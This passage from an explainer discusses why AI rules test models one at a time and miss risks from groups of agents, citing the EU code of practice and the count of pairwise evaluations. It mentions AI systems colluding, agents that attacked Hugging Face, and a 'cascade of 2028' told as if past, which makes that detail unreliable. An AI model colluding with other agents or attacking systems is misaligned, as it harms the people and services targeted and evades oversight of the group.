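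Timing also mattered, because the EU began work on its Act in 2021, when hardly anyone used AI agents. Lawmakers also tend to fit new technology into existing laws, such as those on product safety. Some dangers come from a single model. Officials can find out whether a chatbot can explain how to make a biological weapon by testing it on its own. The White House was considering its order because Anthropic's Mythos and other models could make cyberattacks much easier, a danger that includes people using AI for harm.

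Testing groups of models is also much more work. Testing 20 leading models individually would take 20 evaluations, while testing every pair would take 190 and every group of three would take 1,140. Varying the agents' tasks, tools or numbers would add more. Companies may also refuse to share what they know about their models with competitors.

The wording of some rules does suggest awareness of groups of AIs. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists collusion and miscoordination with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider. But because it treats these as tendencies of a model, each developer is responsible only for its own model's part in a group, and nobody is responsible for the group as a whole.

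This gap is smaller when one company runs all the agents. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instances of a single model, so OpenAI could have tested thousands of them together without a competitor's cooperation, and a regulator could require such a test under a rule written for one model. The cascade of 2028 would be much harder to test for, since its agents belong to cloud providers, power utilities, carmakers and millions of private investors.
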